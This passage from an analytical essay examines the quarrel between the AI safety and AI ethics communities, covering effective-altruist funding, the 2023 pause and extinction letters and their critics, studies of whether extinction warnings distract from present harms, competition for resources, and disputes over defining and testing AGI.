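Most of the first link is documented. Some of the connections were also personal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, as Campos and Schiff recount. At a Truthdig event, Torres said that Bostrom's institute in Oxford had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

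Effective altruists replied that Gebru had grouped together people with different aims. Musk and Thiel had spoken at the movement's conferences, but neither was a typical effective altruist. An investor's stake in an AI company also does not prove that the safety research he supports serves his financial interests. These replies weaken her claim about motives more than her claim that the money had effects.

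The donors' effect is harder to establish. Effective altruists themselves disagree, for example, about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff report that some of them think the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so made AI more dangerous. Its defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else, or a little earlier. This seems plausible, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later. If the defenders are right, OpenAI would have built much the same models without Open Philanthropy.

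### Did the money set the agenda?

Gebru's best example for the second link was an AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The Future Fund sponsored it, and the organisers advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru wrote that she had not seen such an amount in any academic discipline. Prizes that large could easily lead a researcher to choose one topic over another.

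Two researchers inside the field gave more direct evidence. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge published "Democratising Risk", which criticised the study of existential risk for relying too much on the outlook that Torres had attacked. They said colleagues had warned them that they might lose funding over the paper. The warnings did not show that any donor had threatened them, and they published the paper anyway. But funding could capture a field this way without anyone giving orders, because researchers who hear such warnings may keep quiet even if the donor would have welcomed the criticism.

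In September 2022 the Future Fund also announced a competition with prizes of up to $1.5 million and published its estimates about AI for entrants to challenge. It estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it, with disastrous results. An entrant could win a large prize by persuading the fund to lower this figure to 7% or raise it to 35%.

FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) held a successor competition with $225,000 in prizes, which drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023). It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk. AI experts in the tournament gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with a record of accurate predictions gave 0.38%. The award suggests that Open Philanthropy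 was not looking only for alarming estimates.

These prizes are evidence against the cruder charge that researchers had to say what the donors believed. They are a weaker answer to Gebru, because the donors seem to have influenced which questions people asked more than which answers they gave. An entrant could argue that the risk was close to zero, but the competition was still about AGI and when it might arrive. Someone who thought that AGI was a meaningless concept, or that discrimination deserved the money more, had no obvious estimate to try to change.

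Gebru also claimed that the money had shaped AI as a whole, which is more doubtful. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022. Only part of that went to AI, but the total was about 120 times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023. Effective-altruist money could dominate a small field such as AI safety without affecting the rest of the industry much. Its influence on the industry came mostly through OpenAI and Anthropic, whose early decisions other companies copied.

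### From safety research to larger models

Some people in AI safety accept Gebru's third link. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists in one "fossil fuel community", going to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was like this, because people hardly separated the work of making AI safe from making it more powerful.

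One example is the technique that turned language models into useful assistants. In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making future AI do what people wanted. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT. Research meant to make AI safer thus helped make a product attractive, and it would have done so even if a public agency had funded it.

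Larger models would probably still have come without effective altruism, though perhaps later. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, and companies with little interest in AI safety had good commercial reasons to build on it. Much safety research, such as attempts to understand what happens inside a model, also does little to make models larger.

This link is also hard to use as an explanation for the rift because some safety researchers made a complaint similar to Gebru's about the same companies. According to Campos and Schiff, some people who worry about extinction see OpenAI and Anthropic as the main culprits in speeding up AI. In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the community, closed one of its main programmes partly because it feared the programme was helping AI to advance. If larger models had been Gebru's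 only objection, these safety researchers would have been obvious allies.

The last link does not depend on donors. Gebru and her co-authors had already described many of the harms in the Stochastic Parrots paper, mostly with examples from Google and OpenAI. In January 2023 TIME reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT, so making the product safer for its users meant that the workers had to read that material.

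Gebru's preferred alternative also suggests that she objected to more than the funding. She recommended Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that had built language technology for te reo Māori under rules that kept the community in control of its data. The technology served one language and one purpose, and the people who would use it had made it. Changing GPT-3's funders would not have given it any of these features. If a public agency had paid for the same pursuit of general intelligence, Gebru could still have made most of her case against the models, though without the part of her essay about billionaires.

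Without the donors, though, Gebru would have found it harder to connect her case against large models to AI safety. A researcher who studies how to control a future machine does not obviously harm a Kenyan worker. Gebru connected them through the donors, who funded both the research and the companies. Her objections to large models seem to rest mainly on ideas and effects, while her charge that AI safety shares the blame for them relies heavily on this shared funding.

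### How the community grew

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. The paper appeared in 2024 in a special issue of First Monday, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Ahmed told Tech Policy Press that they began the research in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was becoming prominent. She thought his money might give a tightly knit group much more influence.

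An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined four parts of AI safety's epistemic culture: its web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. For example, a forecast that AGI is near makes a career in safety look urgent, and the people who choose that career then write more papers and forecasts.

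Ahmed and colleagues also found that grants from the Future Fund strengthened the community and extended its influence. Ahmed described computer science professors outside the community who used these grants to take a semester off teaching, and who treated the money like any other grant without looking into the donor's beliefs. Such a professor would spend the semester on a question that longtermists wanted answered, even if they never became a longtermist.

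Ahmed also complained about secrecy. She and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to leave out or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. When a philosopher asked her whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers with tobacco money often must, she said that its habits were closer to the opposite. A simple disclosure rule could largely meet this objection to funders, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that AGI is a fantasy.

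The study gives good evidence that money spread the ideas. The evidence that money shaped them is weaker, because Ahmed and colleagues concentrated on one community and did not compare it in depth with a similar one that had different donors. The community's basic ideas are also older than Open Philanthropy and most of the money. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AGI, and turned to its dangers in 2005 after staff realised that a superintelligent machine could harm people.

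Later donors helped decide which version of the ideas won. Yudkowsky's group expected AI to improve very suddenly and to be extremely hard to control. Campos and Schiff describe how, from about 2015, influence passed to people such as Amodei, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who expected slower progress and wanted to work with the companies. Karnofsky already leaned this way before he had much money to give, and his grants helped people who agreed with him. The donors probably made the field more practical and brought it closer to industry.

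Testing real models was less speculative than Yudkowsky's theories, so it should have weakened one objection to AI safety's ideas, but it also tied the field more closely to companies the critics distrusted. Transformer suggests that the field may have lost some of the strengths of academic research by working outside universities. Anyone could publish on the field's forums without peer review, which gave outsiders another reason for doubt.

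### A major donor disappears

The collapse of FTX was close to a natural experiment, because it reduced AI safety's funding without changing its ideas. The Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, and its remaining plans were abandoned. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much the remaining donors could support. If criticism depended mainly on how much technology money the field received, it should eventually have declined, but it grew.

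This favours the view that the critics objected to the ideas, but only slightly, because much of the money remained. Anthropic kept what FTX had invested, and the managers of the bankruptcy later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy soon resumed making grants, and in December 2022 it recommended two, totalling $6.3 million, for the people who had run the forecasting tournament, as Schukraft reports. Critics who objected mainly to the funders therefore still had a rich donor to criticise. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy as a sign of the priority given to long-term risk.

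The fraud also changed what people thought of the money. Bankman-Fried, who had been the best-known example of someone earning a fortune in order to give it away, had taken billions of dollars from his customers, and a jury convicted him in 2023. Critics of AI safety's funders would have had a much stronger reason to object after November 2022, even though there was less money to object to. Objections to the funders can therefore explain the rise in criticism as easily as objections to the ideas.

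News about FTX also introduced many people to effective altruism and longtermism. Some of the new critics may have disliked the ideas as soon as they heard of them, and would have said so earlier if they had known about them. The scandal gave these critics an occasion to object and an audience, but it may not have been their reason for objecting.

ChatGPT probably best explains most of the later growth. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, the same day that WIRED published Gebru's essay, so it cannot have prompted the essay. But within months millions of people were using a language model, governments were asking what to do about AI, and both fields had a much larger public to persuade. The stakes in their quarrel rose just as AI safety lost one of its richest donors, so it is nearly impossible to isolate the effect of losing his money.

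In the first row of the four-case table, which covers technology money and speculative future risk, the result is now "openly hostile by 2022", as expected under all three explanations.

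## The open letters of 2023 and the contest for attention

Two open letters in 2023 brought AI safety's warnings to governments and newspapers. Ethics researchers soon replied, and their replies show how different critics reacted to the same claims. The FTX scandal was only a few months old, so a critic who objected mainly to AI safety's donors had good reason to mention them.

### The pause letter

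In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. It proposed that the laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It also called for watermarks to identify synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

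Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. Reuters first called his foundation the institute's primary donor in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, then corrected this to "a major donor". The largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, Politico reported in 2024. Anyone who tried to explain the letter by the institute's main donor in March 2023 would probably have named Musk instead of Buterin, though both had made their fortunes in technology.

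According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk did not help draft it.

The letter began with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had warned about large language models, partly because people mistake fluent text for understanding, but they had not claimed that the models were intelligent. Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone only meant claiming their support for that sentence. This is a weak defence, because the sentence was about the kind of intelligence that Bender and her co-authors doubted.

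### The Stochastic Parrots authors reply

The authors answered on 31 March in a statement from Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They supported some of the proposals, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI. They wanted companies to disclose what data they train on and to answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including artists, gig workers and immigrants at borders with automated surveillance.

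The authors exaggerated when they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. One of their three examples was the spread of synthetic media, but the signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and had proposed watermarks, which the authors also supported. The complaint was fairer about exploited workers and the use of people's data without consent, because the letter mentioned neither.

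Only one clause of their statement was about research funding. They wrote that decisions about AI should not be up to academics who are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Gebru had put AI safety's donors at the centre of her argument in WIRED four months earlier. In the statement, she and her co-authors mentioned Musk as a rich man who had signed the letter, but did not discuss who paid for the institute.

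Margaret Mitchell, another of the authors, told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". She said its narrative benefited "the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute) and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

The computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, objected for a different reason. She was worried about existential risk but did not accept the scenario in which a machine outsmarts humanity. She had argued that existing AI could already worsen the danger of nuclear war or climate change, for example by influencing people's decisions, and told Reuters that this did not require human-level intelligence.

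The institute replied that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. It also acknowledged assuming that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected. More attention to present harms could have answered one of the critics' complaints, but they would still have rejected this assumption.

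### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Open Philanthropy gave the center about $5.2 million in 2022, and FTX gave it another $6.5 million that year. Both letters of 2023 thus came from organisations that relied heavily on technology fortunes.

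Company heads were now warning that their own products might end humanity, which made it easier to ask what they gained from such warnings. In June, editors at the scientific journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender wrote in Scientific American that corporate labs used "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers.

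The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attacked the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he thought the acceptable risk of human extinction should be lower still. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be extremely sure, and Price did not believe Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure.

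Price's principle is a good reply to the complaint about speculation, provided that the risk is not so tiny or so arbitrary that nobody could act on it. He argued that AI risk meets this condition because many experts think disaster is far more likely than that. An ethics critic who thinks those experts are guessing will not accept his argument. Price also wrote that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn them, unless the motives affect how credible the warning is. The editors' argument about investment was partly an attack on motives, but it was also a claim about the effects of talking about disaster, which could be true even if every warning were sincere.

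The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, shared the fear behind AI safety without depending on the field's donors. Meredith Whittaker still criticised him, mainly because he had not stood up for Gebru and Mitchell when they lost their jobs at Google. Her criticism suggests that independence from those donors was not enough to win the critics over, although Google had paid Hinton for ten years, so he was not free of technology money.

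### Bender's denial of a schism

In the July post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender denied that there had been a schism, arguing that AI safety and AI ethics had never been one field. Scholars such as Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had tried to bring the camps together, assuming that the two shared at least a purpose, but if Bender was right, there was no schism to repair.

Other passages were more hostile. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for the claims that all of AI safety's concerns are rooted in eugenics and that the field's work contains nothing of value. Bender also suggested that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

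This last remark is about what rich people's lives allow them to notice, not about the fact that some of them fund AI safety. It would apply equally to a comfortable professor with a government grant. In 2016, Kate Crawford had made a similar point about affluent white men.

### Fellows in Washington, a summit at Bletchley

On 13 October Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in the US government. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. More than a dozen fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer led the Senate's work on AI, and each of his three main allies on the subject had a fellow on staff. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such posts.

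Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains that Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government for a year or two. Its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Critics told Politico that the funding was a conflict of interest because the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

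Two weeks later more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the AI safety summit that the British government was about to hold at Bletchley Park. They included trade unions, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes much of their letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote risks, while people were already losing jobs or loans because of algorithms. They objected that the corporations that built the most powerful systems were helping to shape the rules, while the people AI affected most were shut out.

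Public money paid for the summit. Sunak said in a speech, reported by Computer Weekly, that Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, more than any other country. This makes Bletchley a useful case for the four-case table's row on other money and speculative future risk. The critics objected despite the public funding, but they also said that work on present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which suggests they did not think future risks were a fantasy. As in the dispute over nanotechnology, they objected strongly but showed little hostility. The case is an imperfect test because technology companies had so much influence at the summit.

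### What the critics objected to

The table below codes six of these texts by the objections they make. A text counts as objecting to funders only if it criticises the people or companies that pay for AI safety, whether for paying, for what they gain or for what they believe. Criticism of technology companies in general does not count. "Speculation" means that the text calls the feared event imaginary, remote or unsupported. "General intelligence" means that it denies that machines have, or will soon have, anything like human intelligence. For a news report, objections from the critics it quotes also count. The rows for Nature, Bender and Politico rest on passages that other writers quote or summarise, so a "no" there is less certain.

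| Text (2023) | Funders | Speculation | General intelligence | Neglect of present harms | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Parrots authors, March | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitchell's remarks, March | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nature editorial, June | No, but companies gain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bender's post, July | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Politico's report, October | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
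| Bletchley letter, October | No, but companies have too much influence | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Mitchell's remark that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI" is the hardest to classify. If "supporters" means donors, she was objecting to what funders gain. Musk was a donor and had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month, so a pause for his competitors could have helped him, but the company did not become public knowledge until April. If "supporters" means people who share the institute's outlook, she was objecting that the letter promoted their priorities over other people's, an objection that would apply whoever paid for it.

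Reuters mentions the Musk Foundation two paragraphs before Mitchell's words, which encourages readers to think of donors, but the reporter chose that order. If a body with only public funding had published the same letter, Mitchell could still have complained that it took questionable ideas for granted and ignored present harms. Most of her criticism would still apply, but the clause about supporters might not, so "unclear" is the most accurate entry.

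All six texts object to speculation and to the neglect of present harms, but only Politico's is mainly about the donors. However, if "funders" included everyone who gains from talk of extinction, five of the six would count as objecting to funders. The critics worried about technology companies much more often than about the philanthropists who paid for AI safety research.

None of the three hostile texts, Nature's editorial, Bender's response and the Stochastic Parrots statement, concentrates on donors. Politico's report does, but it treats the fellowships as a conflict of interest and does not deny that AI safety is a proper field. This suggests that contempt for the ideas had more to do with the hostility than the donors did. However, six texts are very few, and the occasion influenced what people wrote, since a reply to a letter about digital minds will discuss digital minds and an investigation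 of a foundation will discuss its money.

### Grievances that the table leaves out

Bristow and colleagues collected ethics researchers' complaints about AI safety from the press, blogs and social media, and grouped them under five headings: weak evidence, lack of diversity, failures of integrity, an imbalance of resources, and mistreatment. The table captures the complaints about evidence well, and part of the complaint about integrity, which includes both objectionable ideologies and conflicts of interest.

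For conflicts of interest, they cite only Politico's October 2023 article. They discuss the benefits to companies elsewhere in the paper, as a complication that both camps should understand. Objections to AI safety's own donors thus take up little of their list, which supports the table's main result.

The table leaves out two complaints, lack of diversity and mistreatment. The first is that a small group of highly educated, mostly white men cannot judge what matters to everyone else. This is close to an objection to ideas, because a narrow group may overlook things regardless of who funds it. The second is about how people in AI safety behaved. Ethics researchers said that they had dismissed their expertise and gloated over the attention that AI safety warnings received. Hinton told CNN that the concerns of researchers such as Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. A remark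 like that can turn someone against AI safety even if they have never thought about Open Philanthropy.

Bristow and colleagues also list complaints from AI safety researchers, who say that ethics researchers often use insults such as "fetish" and "spicy autocorrect" in place of arguments. Each side could therefore see its own rudeness as a response to the other's.

### The distraction claim

All six texts imply that attention to extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) notes that supporters of this argument include both Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Clegg is very unlikely to have objected to money from the technology industry. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a writer who counts himself part of the safety community,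 suggests that Clegg made the argument because a quarrel between the two camps helps companies avoid regulation.

For warnings about extinction to weaken the response to AI's present harms, they have to make people more concerned about extinction. That concern has to replace concern about present harms, rather than about something unrelated to AI, and officials or donors have to do less about those harms as a result. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay whose four authors include a Google executive, gives a reason to expect this. It argues that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. But those cues could also increase concern about present harms, if alarm about extinction leads people to notice what else AI does.

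Late in 2023 an AI governance researcher closer to the safety camp looked for signs that extinction warnings were distracting from AI's present harms, using evidence from new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. The main new American policy, President Biden's October executive order on AI, covered powerful future systems as well as discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had worked with Gebru on facial analysis, called it "quite comprehensive". Well-known ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction warnings as before it.

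The analysis of searches used data from January 2022 onwards and covered fourteen topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. It tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. Interest in extinction had no clear effect on interest in ten of the fourteen. When it rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1. Interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.3 and interest in Bender by 0.4. So the warnings may have increased attention to some critics while slightly reducing attention to their subject.

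These estimates are fragile. They assume that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted was probably false. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, since most people who make them are not thinking about AI.

The same year, a student on an AI safety course ran an experiment with 82 people. Those who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about biased AI and no less willing to fund research on it. They were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

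*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much larger experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people online in three rounds between February and June 2024. The first and third rounds were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

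Readers who saw headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. It rose by 0.18 points in the first round and by 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons.

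One result did point towards distraction. In the second round, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third round, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias or lost jobs, though they only measured people's views during the survey.

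### Why concern is not a budget

Participants in these experiments could rate both kinds of risk as highly as they liked, but the distraction that critics describe involves limited resources, such as a committee's time or a foundation's money. If a committee spends an afternoon on biological weapons, it has less time for welfare algorithms. A survey can therefore show no distraction even if officials are neglecting present harms.

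The people who allocate these things are also few, and they listen to advisers, donors and colleagues more than to the average newspaper reader. One adviser in a senator's office might matter more than a change in the views of a thousand voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions.

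The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for this kind of distraction. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to loss of control or catastrophic misuse, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. Seats and hours at a summit are fixed, so more time for one subject meant less for another. But the British government said it was handling present harms through existing international bodies and its own regulators. If so, the summit's agenda was a poor guide to the government's overall priorities.

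Politico's report shows that people funded by Open Philanthropy had access to important senators, but not that the senators did anything differently. Blumenthal had co-sponsored a bill in June 2023 to let people sue AI companies over harmful output, the kind of immediate rule that critics feared Congress would neglect. A better test would compare offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived.

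### Competition for resources

If the fields were quarrelling mainly over limited grants and attention, neither the donors nor the ideas would matter much. Two university departments can feud over a budget without disagreeing about ideas. The timing fits this explanation, because the hostility became much more visible in 2023, when governments were deciding what to do about AI and both fields wanted to advise them.

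Total spending on the two fields is hard to compare because neither field has agreed boundaries, and universities and companies pay salaries in both. The closest comparisons are between similar kinds of donor.

| Source of money | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Large foundations | About $330 million that Open Philanthropy had granted by 2023 | More than $200 million that ten foundations promised in November 2023 |
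| Government programmes | £100 million for Britain's taskforce in 2023 | About $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and Amazon, starting in 2019 |
| Grants to one organisation | About $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 | $3.7 million from several foundations to DAIR in 2021 |

AI safety has the larger figure in every row, so ethics researchers had some reason to feel outspent. But the difference is less dramatic than the quarrel might suggest. The ten foundations set no timetable for their promise, which covered broad subjects such as democracy and workers' rights. Open Philanthropy's total built up over about eight years.

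It is also not clear that AI safety's gains took anything away from AI ethics. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which supported much of AI ethics, were not major donors to AI safety. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI, it would more likely have spent the money on pandemics or global health than on DAIR. In Häggström's terms, most of what safety gained came with new money that enlarged the pool.

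Grants to ethics organisations kept growing after the warnings about extinction. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, or $114,000 a year, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Ethics organisations might have received more without the warnings, and foundations often plan grants months ahead. Still, there is no sign that these donors moved money to AI safety.

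Both fields were also small compared with the industry. Lazzaro points out that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the US government in 2022, and Transformer counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. If resources were the main concern, the two fields had good reason to work together against these companies. They supported some of the same laws, including the EU's AI Act, but the quarrel continued.

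Competition is more convincing as an explanation of the fight over attention. Both fields wanted to reach the same journalists, students and legislators, whose time was limited however much foundations spent. This competition helps explain why the complaint about neglect appears in all six texts, and why the quarrel became louder when governments began to listen.

Competition for attention explains much less well why some critics denied that AI safety had a real subject. Rivals for attention usually argue that their own problem is more urgent. Müller and Spielkamp do this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the effects of algorithms. They want people to talk less about AGI and more about who is responsible for today's systems, but they say that they take long-term risks seriously too. A researcher who loses a senator's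 attention to a colleague working on privacy may be annoyed, but she will not claim that privacy problems are imaginary. Bender could describe the attention that AI safety received as wasted only because she already believed that its fears were imaginary.

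## The dispute over general intelligence and the TESCREAL paper, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who calls the fear of a superintelligent machine imaginary has to explain why such a machine won't be built, or why nobody should try to build one. Between 2024 and 2026, several AI ethics researchers argued that general intelligence is a confused concept and a bad goal for research. In the TESCREAL paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres added a history of the people who want to build it. In 2026, AI systems did far better on hard tests, and some broke into other organisations' computers. These events gave both sides evidence they lacked when the dispute began.

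### A goal that nobody has defined

Gebru and Torres collected definitions of AGI from people who work on it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website that explains their paper, reproduces four. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, wanted a program with its own worries and feelings. The entrepreneur Peter Voss wanted a computer that could match an educated person's mind. A standard textbook describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. A machine that could do most paid work without feeling anything would meet OpenAI's definition but not Pennachin and Goertzel's.

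Many useful concepts lack an agreed definition. Biologists, for example, count species while still arguing about what a species is. The critics therefore have to show that the vagueness of "AGI" does some damage. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul, Hancox-Li and colleagues (2025) try to do so in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. In one, researchers use the same word and wrongly believe they agree. In another, a team relies on a system's generality to put off deciding what the system is for. In a third, a goal wins support because of luck or incentives instead of merit.

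Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals. If it must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is about as vague as AGI, and OpenAI would say it is already doing it. Their case for specific goals is stronger, and it would apply equally to a government that made AGI a national project.

Two of the paper's sixteen authors, Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had criticised the 2023 pause letter. Dori-Hacohen also worries about existential risk, so her co-authorship shows that someone can fear a catastrophe from AI and still think AGI is a poor goal.

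Emily Bender goes further and rejects the idea of intelligence behind the goal. She separates three things that researchers call generality. A system may work well on data it has not seen before. One type of algorithm may suit many tasks, although engineers train a separate system for each. Or an algorithm may learn as flexibly as a person does, and she thinks pursuing this last ability leads to bad science and social harm. She argues that the products sold as AI are all separate systems built for particular purposes. That is true of programs that play chess or predict how proteins fold, but less true of a large language model, which can translate, write code and answer legal questions. Bender would say that the model only predicts likely words and that people imagine any intelligence behind them.

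### Tests for a machine that does everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Bender and others challenged the evidence for general ability in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything. Researchers had treated ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as a test of visual understanding, and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, as a test of language understanding. Raji and her co-authors argued that any such collection is finite and reflects its makers' choices. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks, but not that it has the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

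A year later Raji and other colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many AI products do not work. As Bender summarises the argument, some products attempt an impossible task, such as spotting criminals by their faces. Others have engineering faults, break down in ordinary use, or do less than the seller claims. This was also a criticism of AI ethics, because researchers who ask whether a product is fair often assume that it works.

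Gebru and Torres turned the argument about tests into one about safety. In the part of their abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they contrast systems for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods, with "undefined systems", which nobody can test properly. Engineers who know what traffic a bridge will carry can work out what load to test, but a machine that is supposed to do anything has no defined set of uses to test. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model it advertised for summarising papers and solving mathematics problems, among other tasks. According to Globaia, Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users were getting authoritative-sounding nonsense about subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

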